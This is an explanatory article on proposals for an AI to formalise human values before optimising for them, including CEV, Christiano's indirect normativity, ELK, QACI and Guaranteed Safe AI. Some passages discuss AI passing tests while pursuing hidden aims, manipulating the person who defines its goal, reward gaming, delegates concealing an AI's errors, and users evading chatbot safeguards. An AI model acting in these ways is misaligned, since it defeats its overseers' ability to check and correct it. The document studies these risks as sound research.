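# Having an AI formalise human values before optimising for them

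## The two-stage plan and the problem it answers

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. One proposal, the *two-stage plan*, splits this job in two. In the first stage, called *formalisation*, an AI works out the *value criterion* of a person or group, which is the standard by which they judge outcomes or actions as better or worse. The AI turns this criterion into a *specification*, an explicit statement precise enough to settle new cases without asking them again. In the second stage, the same AI or another one optimises for the specification.

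The basic division is older than today's language models. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) separated the "What?" from the "How?" by having one model learn from a user's feedback what counts as success, then training an agent against that model. Robotics research already uses a small version of the plan. A language model reads a description of a task and writes a reward function, a short program that scores behaviour during training. A simulated robot learns from the scores, and the language model revises the program based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems of this kind, rewards written this way typically far surpass the ones people write.

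### Why people want a precise criterion and struggle to write one

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to shelters, pantries and similar organisations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year with the charity building an algorithm to choose the recipients. Each dispatcher was placing over 100 donations by hand on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the food. That split was the unplanned result of many small decisions made for convenience. An explicit criterion would let a machine handle the volume and give people a stated rule to challenge. Leike and colleagues similarly favour keeping the objective separate from the agent, because anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

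People are bad at writing such things down, even when they know exactly what they want. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write a reward function for an agent in a toy world on a small grid. The agent should spend as many time steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. They tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns as much reward as being fed, the agent can maximise its reward by standing by the water and drinking. Practitioners mostly cope by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design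 for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight self-driving projects with a described design process had adjusted the reward by hand until the result looked satisfactory.

For goals that go beyond a grid, the classic statement of the difficulty is *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares defines the *value learning problem* as how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. One of his examples is an old suggestion by the researcher Bill Hibbard to train a recogniser for human happiness from faces, voices and posture, then have a powerful AI maximise what it detects. The most efficient way to do that is to mass-produce tiny animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. The goal counts happy-looking things but doesn't specify their size or moral worth, and Soares quotes Stuart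 Russell, who writes that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Banning puppets does not help much, because the system still maximises the count and switches to the closest method that is still allowed.

Soares answers this problem with an analogy. Nobody can write a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but people can label the cats they see, and a machine can learn from the labels. The two-stage plan rests on the hope that values are similar, and that people can judge individual cases far better than they can state rules.

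There is some direct evidence for this, though it is weaker than the slogan suggests. In *WeBuildAI*, participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted a model to their choices. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Fourteen people then answered 50 new comparisons. On average, the learned models matched 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules matched 78%. Ten of the 15 who picked a favourite preferred the learned model, but for many of them it was also the one they had finished most recently. However, the researchers had supplied the list of factors, so the rule-writers didn't have to think of everything that matters, which may be the hardest part.

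### Four steps, and what can go wrong at each

The plan needs someone to collect evidence of the criterion, translate the evidence into a specification, check the specification, and optimise for it. (Someone also has to tell the first AI what faithful formalisation means, which is a specification problem of its own.)

The evidence about people's values is whatever they say, choose, demonstrate or rate, and it varies with how one asks. One member of staff at 412 Food Rescue favoured income and poverty when writing rules, but weighted travel time heavily when judging pairs of recipients, because the pairs reminded her of the daily work. She chose the model based on the pairs. A shelter director chose his written rule, even though his learned model predicted his choices better (90% against 76%), because he thought policy should follow from principles. By his own account, an AI that had only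 his choices would have got his values wrong. The evidence also omits points that seem too obvious to mention. Soares's example is that nobody assembling examples of good and bad outcomes would think to include a puppet imitating happiness and mark it worthless.

Language models have changed the translation step most. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues optimistically that people can describe the behaviour they want in words and let the model write the reward code, with its training on human text supplying common sense that hand-written formulas lack. Work on allocating scarce resources is more cautious. *Balancing Act* (2024) warns that when an instruction names two priority groups, a carelessly chosen reward can send plenty to low-income people and nothing to older ones. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), a paper on planning clinics, identifies the bottleneck as turning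 nuanced expert advice into numbers at all. There may also be two translations, first into a specification and then into the material used for training, and a good specification can still be encoded poorly. *How to specify an alignment target*, an essay on the components of such targets, distinguishes the detailed specification, which the public can read and debate, from the "trainable encoding", which consists of the ratings, prompts and example data that shape the model.

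Checking catches less than one might expect. In one round of Eureka, a well-known reward-writing system, the language model produced eight reward functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed verification, but after training the best gave 89% task success and the worst gave 0%. Watching the finished behaviour is a stronger test, but only where success is visible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that when two of its researchers rated videos of trained robots, their judgements of whether the task was done correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm movements, 0.36 for assisting patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Two raters is a tiny sample, but a plausible explanation is that video does not show how hard a robot is pressing.

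Optimisation then exposes whatever the earlier steps missed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once something optimises for it. A robot in the same study learned to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark, which was also a specification, even though at one point it pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

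### A worked example: allocating donated food

Suppose a charity tells an AI: "send it where need is greatest, but do not wear out the drivers". The AI takes the poverty rate around each recipient as its measure of need and driving time as its measure of wear, and proposes:

score = *k* × poverty rate (in percentage points) − driving time (in minutes)

The weight *k* is the number of extra minutes of travel that one more point of poverty justifies. The scores for three fictional recipients are as follows.

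| Recipient | Poverty rate | Drive | Refrigerator | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 50% | 50 min | yes | −25 | 0 | **150** |
| Shelter | 40% | 20 min | no | 0 | **20** | 140 |
| School club | 25% | 10 min | yes | **2.5** | 15 | 90 |

The school club wins when *k* is below 2/3, the shelter wins between 2/3 and 3, and the pantry wins above 3. The charity's sentence is compatible with all three results. Lee and colleagues observe that people who fully agree on principles still tend to disagree about weights and thresholds, so the number has to come from somewhere other than the principle. Judgements about particular cases can supply it. If a dispatcher would pick the shelter over the pantry, their *k* is below 3, and if they would also pick it over the school club, their *k* is above 2/3. With enough choices the range narrows. *A Voting-Based System for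 Ethical Decision Making* (2017) mentions that in the 412 Food Rescue project, where many people answered up to 100 such questions, the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Now suppose the donation is a carload of cooked chicken and everyone agrees that *k* = 1. The shelter wins with 20 points, but it has no refrigerator. Food banks treat cold storage as a basic requirement. Feeding San Diego's *Food Rescue Temperature Transportation Logs* (2025) set a limit of 41°F (5°C) for cooked food, and St. Mary's Food Bank's *Grocery Rescue Program Guide* (2023) requires agencies storing rescued food to have a refrigerator and a freezer. The top-scoring choice feeds nobody or makes people ill, and choosing *k* more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

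The charity meant having a refrigerator to be a condition, not a weight. Adding ten points for a refrigerator puts the school club ahead of the shelter at *k* = 1, by 25 to 20. At *k* = 1.5 the shelter leads again, 40 to 37.5, because its greater need outweighs the ten points, even though the chicken would spoil there. When Lee and colleagues tested their own algorithm, they removed recipients that could not handle the type of donation before scoring the rest. The formula has other gaps that would take longer to show up, such as counting the minutes of one trip but not how drivers wear out over weeks.

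### The forms a specification can take

The score is a small *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is precise in the strongest sense because it ranks any two outcomes, including ones its author never imagined. This is useful but also rather dangerous, as the chicken example shows. A *logical constraint*, such as "no chilled food to a site without a refrigerator", only divides plans into permitted and forbidden. It is precise in the sense that a computer can decide whether a plan is permitted, once someone has defined "chilled". It does not help choose among permitted plans.

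A *reward model* is a trained model that scores an AI's outputs in place of a human judge. The charity could train one on thousands of past decisions by good dispatchers. It would return an exact number for any case, but nobody could tell from the model what criterion it was applying. Leike and colleagues accept this drawback because some intentions may have no precise formal statement, and learning may be the only way to capture them.

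Values written in ordinary language are readable, but a person or model has to interpret them. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often drafted by a language model, that another model uses to grade an answer. A good test of its precision is whether different graders give the same marks. A *constitution* or *model spec* is a document in which a developer states in ordinary language how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's document a "formal framework", but it is formal in the way a company policy is, not a mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts guiding a model through clear rules and decision procedures with guiding it through cultivated judgement. A document that relies on judgement can be precise only in the sense that a competent reader would decide most cases as the writer would have.

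### Knowing, stating and acting

Arguments about the plan often conflate three questions: whether an AI knows the criterion, whether it can state the criterion in a form people can use, and whether it will act on it.

Predicting what people would approve of may be the easiest of them. Simple weighted sums did it fairly well for food donations. But being able to predict approval does not mean being able to state the criterion behind it. Booth's experts were given the task and still wrote the wrong four numbers, and the language model in Eureka wrote both a reward that worked and one that failed completely from the same task description. A model could likewise predict every decision a charity makes and still produce a poor formula when asked for one.

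Understanding human values is also separate from acting on them. Soares points out that people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is wrong. They understand the process that made them but keep their own aims, and a machine could do the same with its makers. Behavioural tests do not fully settle the matter, since a system that models being observed may pass them all while pursuing something else. The converse failure is just as possible, since an AI that faithfully maximises the food score would deliver the chicken to the shelter.

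So a model that answers ethical questions well has shown that it knows something about the criterion, but the two-stage plan also needs the other two. There are four main views on how to get them, or whether to try. One is to define the criterion mathematically, as whatever a person or group would conclude after idealised reflection, and leave the AI to work out what that is. A more limited approach is to have AI write specifications for particular tasks and systems, which people can audit and machines can check. Others think ordinary language is already precise enough when a capable model reads it. And some hold that no learned criterion should ever count as final, so that an AI stays unsure what people want and keeps learning from them.

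## First view: define the criterion mathematically, as the outcome of idealised reflection

Supporters of the first view write down a process of reflection and define the criterion as whatever that process would conclude, instead of trying to write down what people value. The view relies on people's ability to improve on a first attempt. A dispatcher who thought about the food-bank formula for long enough would notice that the chicken shouldn't go to a shelter without a refrigerator. After a few months of watching the results, they might also decide that they had set the weight on poverty wrong.

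The main attraction is that a definition can be short and exact even when what it defines is not. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay critical of the approach, compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This one-line definition fixes *n* exactly, though nobody will ever count those primes. A mathematician can still estimate *n* well without counting them. The hope is that an AI could similarly estimate human values from a definition without computing them exactly.

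The approach also lets people leave philosophical questions, such as which beings matter morally, to the process of reflection. If they wrote a list of values instead, they would have to answer those questions in advance, and any mistakes would become permanent. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 forum post, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that with catastrophe looming, people should concentrate on avoiding death and leave what philosophy they can to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

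This changes the two-stage plan a lot. People write the definition, and the AI works out what it refers to while already acting on its best guess. The AI may never produce a specification that anyone can read, in which case people can inspect the process but not the conclusion.

### From extrapolated volition to indirect normativity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

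Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. If Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B, knowing more would lead him to choose box B. Thinking faster matters when another week's thought would lead him to a plan he prefers. The clause about the people we wish we were deals with conflicts within one person. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded. His extrapolated volition would then not include the murder. Growing up together matters because someone reasoning alone would miss what people learn from each other.

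The AI should act only where the extrapolation converges and people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky described three things that should make it cautious. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. All three should make the AI more reluctant to do something than to prevent something. If our distant future selves would probably place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should shut down or call a programmer, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely.

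None of this is a formal definition. Yudkowsky called the calculation "something complicated" and thought that writing it as an ordinary program was hopeless. A generally intelligent AI would have to learn how to do it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider family of approaches *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea widely known, but Christiano had used the name two years earlier in the title of the first serious attempt to make the idea precise.

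### Christiano's 2012 construction

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he thought was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without caveats would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

The first step is to pick out one human. Researchers record a large amount of data about that person, such as neuroimaging, and define *H* as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. Nobody runs this search, because it only needs to have a definite answer.

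The second step gives *H* an idealised computer, *T*, with unlimited memory and time, in which to think. *T* is easy to specify, for example with a textbook definition of a Turing machine or a formal description of Python running without memory limits. *H* could use it to build pleasant surroundings, create emulations of other people as colleagues, and work for centuries. However, if *H* accidentally starts a program that never ends, the definition has no output. Christiano suggested stopping routine programs after, say, a million years, but *H* must eventually be able to run computations of any length, so no time limit can catch every mistake.

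The third step takes the output as the AI's goal, *U*. In the simplest version, *H* outputs a utility function. In Christiano's own version, the output is a single number that the AI tries to make as large as possible. *H* can end by writing a program that works out what the AI does and scores it, so that the AI gets a high number by behaving as *H* would want. This way, nobody has to decide beforehand whether to assign utility to worlds, histories or something else.

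The AI reasons about *H* and *T* without running them, as the mathematician reasons about the primes. People already suspect that *U* would count torture as bad, so an AI that can follow any reasoning people can follow would avoid torture from the start.

Christiano later handed over even more. To maximise expected utility an AI needs a theory of probability and of what it means for an action to cause an outcome, and philosophers still argue about both. *Indirect decision theory* proposes skipping the utility of worlds and defining the value of an action directly:

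*U′*(*a*) = how good I would judge action *a* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

If the reflection judges actions rather than possible worlds, it can settle which decision theory to use. Actions are also "close to home", whereas judging an entire possible world might require a person to become someone very different. However, the reflection then has to foresee the consequences of an action at least as well as the AI does.

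### The 2021 version

An AI clever enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract *U*, and people in a bizarre hypothetical world might reach conclusions that real people never would. To address these worries, an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), bases a revised definition on questions about people in the ordinary future.

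The report is mainly about how to get an AI to disclose what it knows. Its running example is an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. If someone tampers with the camera, the AI should report it, even though a person watching the screen would believe the diamond was safe. ARC looked for a narrow solution that yields honest answers to clear questions people can understand, such as "will I have eaten by tomorrow?" The appendix tries to use such questions to answer ones that don't meet that standard, such as "is this plan good for the far future?"

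Suppose a user called Ana has an AI that is considering many actions, each leading to a different possible world, and most of those worlds contain a version of Ana tomorrow. She asks plain questions about these future Anas and picks the one she would most trust to take over her decisions, who becomes her first delegate, *H₁*. For example, she would pick an Ana who has eaten over an otherwise identical one who missed a meal because the AI locked a door. The AI then predicts whom *H₁* would pick from the same set of worlds, which gives *H₂*, and so on for a very long time. Finally, it chooses the action it predicts the last delegate, *H*_limit, would like best.

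Each choice covers only about a day, but the chain of choices extends much further. Ana may have no idea whether some alien form of life deserves moral concern, but a delegate far down the chain has had time to learn. Her AI doesn't need to predict that delegate's verdict, since it can keep people safe, gather resources and influence for them, and wait until they know what they want. ARC expects this to be feasible because an AI seeking power for itself would face much the same forecasting problem about its own future copies.

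That depends on some fairly large assumptions. Keeping people safe and reasonably happy must take few resources, even while the AI competes for influence. People must also accept that AI will mostly provide the basics while they make up their minds. ARC acknowledges that the definition is not fully precise, and it leaves open how to choose delegates when the future is uncertain.

The bigger change is in the AI's role. The 2012 version replaced human reflection with a calculation, whereas in the 2021 version people reflect in their own lives while the AI protects them. *how is arc planning to use elk* describes ARC's work in these terms and rejects the idea of AI as a substitute for people deciding how they want to develop.

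### QACI: locating a question and its answer

Orthogonal, a small research organisation, kept the mathematics and tried to complete it. Its programme, *formal-goal alignment*, requires a goal made entirely of mathematics, because an AI's concepts break and re-form as it learns. A goal that depends on the AI's concept of "human" or "harm" could therefore change its meaning, while a formula keeps its meaning however much the AI rewrites itself. A formula is good if a computer with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given it as a goal. The remaining task is to build an AI with limited computing power that approximates those actions well enough.

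Orthogonal's leading candidate is the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI. In outline, a file containing a question appears on someone's computer, and some time later the person saves an answer. This actually happens once. The formula refers to what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question. The method requires no brain scan, and the person stays in their normal surroundings.

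The difficulty is that a formula has no built-in way to refer to a particular computer on Earth. Leake and Persson, of Orthogonal, set out the full mathematics, which works roughly as follows.

1. Consider every universe that a computer could generate from some starting state, with most weight on simple starting states.
2. Search these universes for the question file *q*. A "location" consists of two programs. The program *f* splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and *g* puts a file and everything else back together.
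3. Use *g* to replace *q* with a new question *q′* of the same length, and let the altered world run forward.
4. Look through its possible futures for an answer. A valid answer carries a signature, a long string computed from the answer and *q′* by a deliberately expensive function, which ties the answer to that question and separates it from random bits.

An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, acknowledged that a given way of splitting up the world would return garbage in nearly all other worlds. The hope was that the cases where it works would outweigh the noise. In the full version, the weight of a location depends mainly on:

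simplicity of *f* and *g* × average of (shared past ÷ running time)

The average runs over all possible replacement files. "Shared past" measures how much history the original and altered worlds have in common, so a *g* that alters half the planet to change one file gets little weight. Slow programs also get little weight.

The first counterfactual question is, in effect, "return a good scoring of actions". The answer must be a piece of mathematics that defines a scoring function *u*, which gives every action a number from 0 to 1. This mathematics can itself ask QACI further questions. One person working for a short interval could therefore pass notes to another counterfactual version of themselves, and build a very long reflection out of short sessions. With simple averaging, the score that the AI tries to maximise is:

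Score(*a*) = Σₕ *w*(*h*) × Σᵤ *p*(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*a*)

Here *h* is a complete hypothesis about which universe this is and where the files are, *w*(*h*) is its weight, and *p*(*u* | *h*) is the share of answers under *h* that give the scoring function *u*. The formula contains nothing about human values, so if the person at the computer cared only about making diamonds, it would define a diamond-maximiser.

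In a companion piece written as a dialogue, Leake suggests an AI that receives this formula, returns one action, such as a command for a computer to execute, and then halts. The action would almost certainly build a better AI. This setup spares the designers from specifying how the first AI should learn and act over time.

### MetaEthical.AI: reading values off the brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is also a complete mathematical definition. It assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. It is meant to extract each person's values from that model, rather than from what the person would say after thinking for a long time.

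The definition first identifies the decision algorithm that a brain is running. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure, compress the person's behaviour well, and interpret the person charitably, as making reasonable sense. Next, the definition assigns meanings to the algorithm's internal states. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and more complex thoughts refer to things such as "the cause of these sensations". It then identifies the standards the person uses to decide what to value, and works out what follows from them.

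Ku argues that Christiano's 2012 version, by simulating a whole person, also simulates their biases and blind spots, and that it would be cleaner to extract only the reasoning the person endorses. Critics ask how the formula could distinguish this reasoning from biases, since what one person calls a bias another may call a taste. Ku answers that the person's own standards for reflection decide, but this helps only if those standards are reasonably clear and the theory identifies them correctly. A definition like Ku's assumes a particular account of what values and meanings are, whereas Christiano's leaves those questions to *H*.

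Another objection is that human goals may depend on what lies outside the head, as a thermostat's goal does. The same metal spring can switch on a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell which temperature the thermostat is "trying" to reach by looking at the spring. Ku replies that human reasoning, unlike a spring, contains a model of the causes of its own sensations, so it can refer to the outside world from within.

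### Whether the formula points at the right person

Christiano identified problems with this approach before publishing his own construction. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) examines attempts to define a person as the simplest program that reproduces the data about them. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, that program may describe the entire universe without isolating the person. Worse, someone with far greater computing power could be simulating the person and controlling what the experiment records. The simplest explanation of the data might then involve the simulator, who could choose what the "person" says next.

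Ordinary modelling errors are probably a lesser problem than a simulator who wants to be mistaken for the person. A slightly broken model of a brain predicts gibberish, so the recordings rule it out, but such a simulator would match them perfectly.

An invented example shows how this could affect QACI. Suppose the correct hypothesis has weight 0.6, and the real person scores action A at 0.5 and action B at 0. A false hypothesis, in which an impostor planted the file, has weight 0.4, and the impostor scores A at 0 and B at 1. The weighted totals are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so the AI chooses B, as the impostor wants, even though the correct hypothesis has more weight.

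Leake and Persson's defences mostly aim to shrink that 0.4. The formula penalises complicated and slow programs, and it selects the matches closest in time so that an attacker can't capture the location by copying the file later. It also uses two large bodies of data about the world, one created before the question and one after, to help fix the place and the order of events. These are sensible precautions, but Leake and Persson describe the resulting score only as "hopefully" good. They do not prove that the real person outweighs all the impostors, and the example suggests that outweighing them might not be enough.

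### Whether the AI can influence its own goal

If an AI's goal is whatever a hypothetical person outputs, the AI has a reason to want that person to output something easy to satisfy. The AI could influence the person even though they exist only in a definition. The person may want to simulate the AI to decide how to grade it, and the AI's behaviour would then affect what they see.

A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* argued that the hypothetical process should take no input and should not run the AI inside itself. Christiano partly agreed, but said that once the people inside are capable enough, they would want to let the AI in, because they control it by grading its behaviour. The protection therefore depends on their judgement about when this is safe. Leake's QACI formula is similarly deterministic and takes no input, so its true value is fixed whatever the AI does. This prevents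 direct tampering, but a person inside the formula could still reason about the AI and respond to what it would do.

The LessWrong post *an argument against indirect normativity* reports a further problem that Christiano agreed was serious. The post withholds the details because the forum had banned the subject. Yudkowsky replied there that a distant agent could use blackmail to take over any AI whose designers hadn't prepared for it, whether or not they had defined its goal indirectly. His reply doesn't solve the problem.

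The 2021 version has a more practical defence. The people who judge a possible future are not the people living in it, so the AI gains nothing by making that future's inhabitants easy to please. For manipulation by outsiders, *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a ten-second advertisement chosen to make the viewer devote their life to paperclips five years later. The viewer could not spot the trick, but nearly all the versions of them who saw other advertisements think that paperclips are a poor use of a life. The AI can give more weight to what most versions conclude. This fails if the unusual case is the healthy one. In ARC's counterexample, people slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres, so averaging over atmospheres would give the most weight to the judgements of people who have gone mad. The suggested repair is to favour conditions close to those that humans are adapted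 to.

Even if this works, a later delegate who realises that the AI made a bad choice years ago may prefer not to mention it, because correcting the choice would mean that the delegate never exists.

### Whether an AI could use such an abstract definition

Critics worried from the beginning that an AI would be unable to learn anything useful from *U*, or would use vast resources trying. The standard reply is that people can already draw some conclusions about *U*, so an AI as clever as people can too. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, one critic tested this reply with a thought experiment. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse, and an instruction to recover the data by brute force. *U* is mathematically unchanged, and people would still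 expect it to condemn torture, but an AI that had only the formula could not work that out.

The answer was that the AI can use information from outside the formula. If it recognises that humans are good at predicting other humans, it can borrow their models or ask them. The critic was not convinced, because the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and nobody knows how to define "torture" for it. Leake makes the same reply with an everyday example, in a dialogue where one character asks whether another, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer would require simulating the universe up to that moment, but anyone in the room can guess without doing that.

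Whether such guesses are good enough depends on how strange the people in the definition are. An AI that knows a lot about people could probably predict that someone would condemn torture, but it has much less evidence about what a mind would say after centuries inside an unlimited computer. The 2021 version helps because its delegates live in ordinary futures. A long chain of delegates could still lead to a world that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI doesn't need to understand unlikely worlds to gain power. Christiano therefore proposes delegating only to people much like those who will actually exist.

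### Whether reflection ends up somewhere good

In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, a reader objected that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or ill, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would begin by making a pleasant place to work and finding company. That addresses the person's misery, but they might also use the computer for endless entertainment and put off the work forever. Early choices about the surroundings could also shape all the later ones. Christiano himself pointed out that the person would soon realise their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant feared that if human values are partly selfish, the simulated people would direct the AI to serve them instead of biological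 people.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the set-up hides value judgements. Someone has to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even whether to let the modelled person go hungry is a difficult choice, because hungry people are less charitable, but having known hunger is part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. These choices would matter little if nearly all careful reflection led to the same conclusions. That is possible, according to the essay, but too uncertain to bet the future on.

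ARC replies in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that people already run this risk. Their choices now affect who they become, and small errors can add up with or without AI. They can stay as cautious about changing themselves as they are now, and if their future selves can't work out what is good, there is little hope of a solution anyway. This is a fair defence of the 2021 version, where the delegates lead ordinary lives. It is a much weaker defence of the 2012 version, because no human has ever reflected under anything like those conditions.

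### What the definitions still lack

None of these definitions is ready to give to an AI. Christiano wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with the 2012 version, which he valued mainly because it was exact enough to criticise. ARC offered the 2021 version as a sketch to develop in later articles. Ku accepts that a practical form of MetaEthical.AI would have to replace its complete model of the brain with approximations.

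The QACI mathematics is detailed, but parts of it are provisional. Leake and Persson left open how to combine the scoring functions. Options include simple averaging and a bargaining rule that makes threats between functions harder. They also had no formal way to rule out that *f* and *g* compute the signature themselves, which could let the search return an answer that nobody wrote.

The plan also needs an AI that takes a formula as its goal. Orthogonal argues that developers can't choose the goal of a powerful agent that emerges from current training methods, so someone must design a new kind of system. In *Orthogonal*, the organisation's founding announcement, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". However, Orthogonal put the chance that its plan would save the world below 50%, and perhaps below 10%.

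## Second view: let AI write limited specifications that people can audit and machines can check

In the second view, people and AI write down a few properties that a system must have, without trying to formalise everything else people care about. Experts check the wording, and a computer checks a proof that the system has those properties. For example, a charity can specify that cooked chicken must not go to a site that has no refrigerator, and it doesn't need a complete theory of human values to do so.

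The fullest statement of this view is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their main complaint is that testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want developers of dangerous AI to meet the much stricter standards that apply to builders of aircraft and nuclear plants. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven limit on the probability of harm.

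### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee needs three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

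Suppose an AI plans the food charity's deliveries. The world model predicts the temperature of the chicken at each stage, allowing for traffic and faulty refrigerators. The specification might require the chance of any cooked food spending two hours above 5°C to stay below 1%. The plan goes to the drivers only if the verifier can show that it meets this condition.

The AI that wrote the plan can stay a black box, because the verifier checks the plan itself, not the AI's reasons for choosing it. Unlike most other versions of the two-stage plan, the second view doesn't require the AI to adopt the charity's criterion as its own goal, as long as the verifier rejects every plan that breaks the rule.

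Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. At Level 9, the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, assuming the world model is right. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. People can rely on a long proof without understanding it, because the program that checks it may need only a few hundred lines of code. But they have to understand the world model and the specification, since a proof can't establish whether those are right.

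### Eight levels of specification

The paper also ranks specifications, by how much safety each kind would provide if someone made it work. The charity examples below are invented.

| Level | Kind of specification | What the charity might have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI just plans deliveries |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions | Staff rate how safe the plans look |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Don't endanger anyone's health" |
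| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, fairly easy properties | No cooked food to a site without a refrigerator |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks supplying some concepts | No spoiled food to any site, where a network decides from photos what is spoiled |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and humans audit, combined into a whole | AI-written definitions of "spoiled", "refrigerated" and "delivered", each checked by an expert |
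| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A complete food-safety standard in logic |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | No separate charity rules needed |

Constitutions and model specs belong at Level 2, because a black-box AI interprets them. Level 5 most closely matches the two-stage plan. An AI writes the specification in separate parts, so a refrigeration engineer can check the definition of "refrigerated" without reading the rest. Level 7 is roughly what proponents of the first view hope to define indirectly.

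The scale is a bit awkward because it combines who wrote the specification, how much it covers and whether people can read it. A Level 5 specification could cover one machine or an entire industry, so people can't judge from the level alone how much protection they're getting.

According to the paper, AI should be able to help not only by writing specifications but also by criticising them, or by finding cases where two candidates give different results. For example, suppose one definition of "refrigerated" requires a refrigerator and another requires one with free space. An AI could point out that the pantry's refrigerator is full on Fridays, so the definitions give different results for a Friday delivery. The charity then has a concrete case to decide, which is much easier than anticipating the problem without help.

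Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* opposes fully automating the modelling, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes or even its scheming. Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, wants narrow AI assistants to help human experts, who can still audit the result.

### Specifications that an AI can finish satisfying

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications that score the state of the world without an upper limit. They say it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure".

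"Rescue as much food as possible" has no such limit. However well the charity's AI does, one more kilogram would be better, so it always has a reason to lengthen the drivers' shifts or take vans from another charity. If the goal is instead "rescue at least two tonnes this week, with probability at least 95%", a plan that meets the target gains nothing by being more extreme. The puppets that imitate happiness in Soares's example depend on a goal without a limit, because a maximiser can always do better by making more of them.

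A limit on the score is not quite enough, though. A probability can't exceed 100%, but an AI told to maximise the probability of rescuing two tonnes could still go to great lengths to raise it from 99% to 99.9%. A threshold removes this incentive. In the paper's formal definition, a system passes if its score falls in a permitted range, and it gains nothing by going further into the range.

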